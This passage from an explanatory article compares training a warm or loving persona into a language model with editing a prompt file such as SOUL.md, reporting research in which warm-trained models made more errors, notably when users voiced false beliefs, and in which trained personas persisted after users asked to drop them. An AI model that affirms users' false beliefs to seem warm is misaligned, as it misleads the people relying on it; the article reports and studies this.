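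The warm models' error rate was, on average, 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on its four tests run from 4.9 to 8.6.) The difference was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, because any extra training could make answers worse. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so warmth itself seems to have caused most of the harm. A system prompt asking for warmth also raised error rates, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

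Such losses can be hard to notice, because the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Maiya and colleagues likewise report that only the malicious persona had much effect on ability. But their loving version of Qwen scored 47.4% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 54.7% for the original. The loving versions of Llama and Gemma had no such loss, so the effect probably depends on the model as well as the persona.

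Training also takes far more work than editing a file. Ana can add a sentence to SOUL.md and test it in the next session. To train the same change, someone has to generate thousands of examples, run the training and check for side effects. Some companies let customers train their models, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but customers lose the trained model when the company withdraws it. Ana could still give her file to the replacement model, whereas a trained character would have to be trained again.

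Nobody can read the result of training the way Ana reads three lines of text. A developer can publish the constitution, but Lambert notes that outsiders can't check how much effort a company puts into making its models follow one. If a trained assistant is too wary, Ana can't fix this by deleting a line. She could use the prompt to ask for less caution, but the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained mostly persisted even when a user told the model to drop them.
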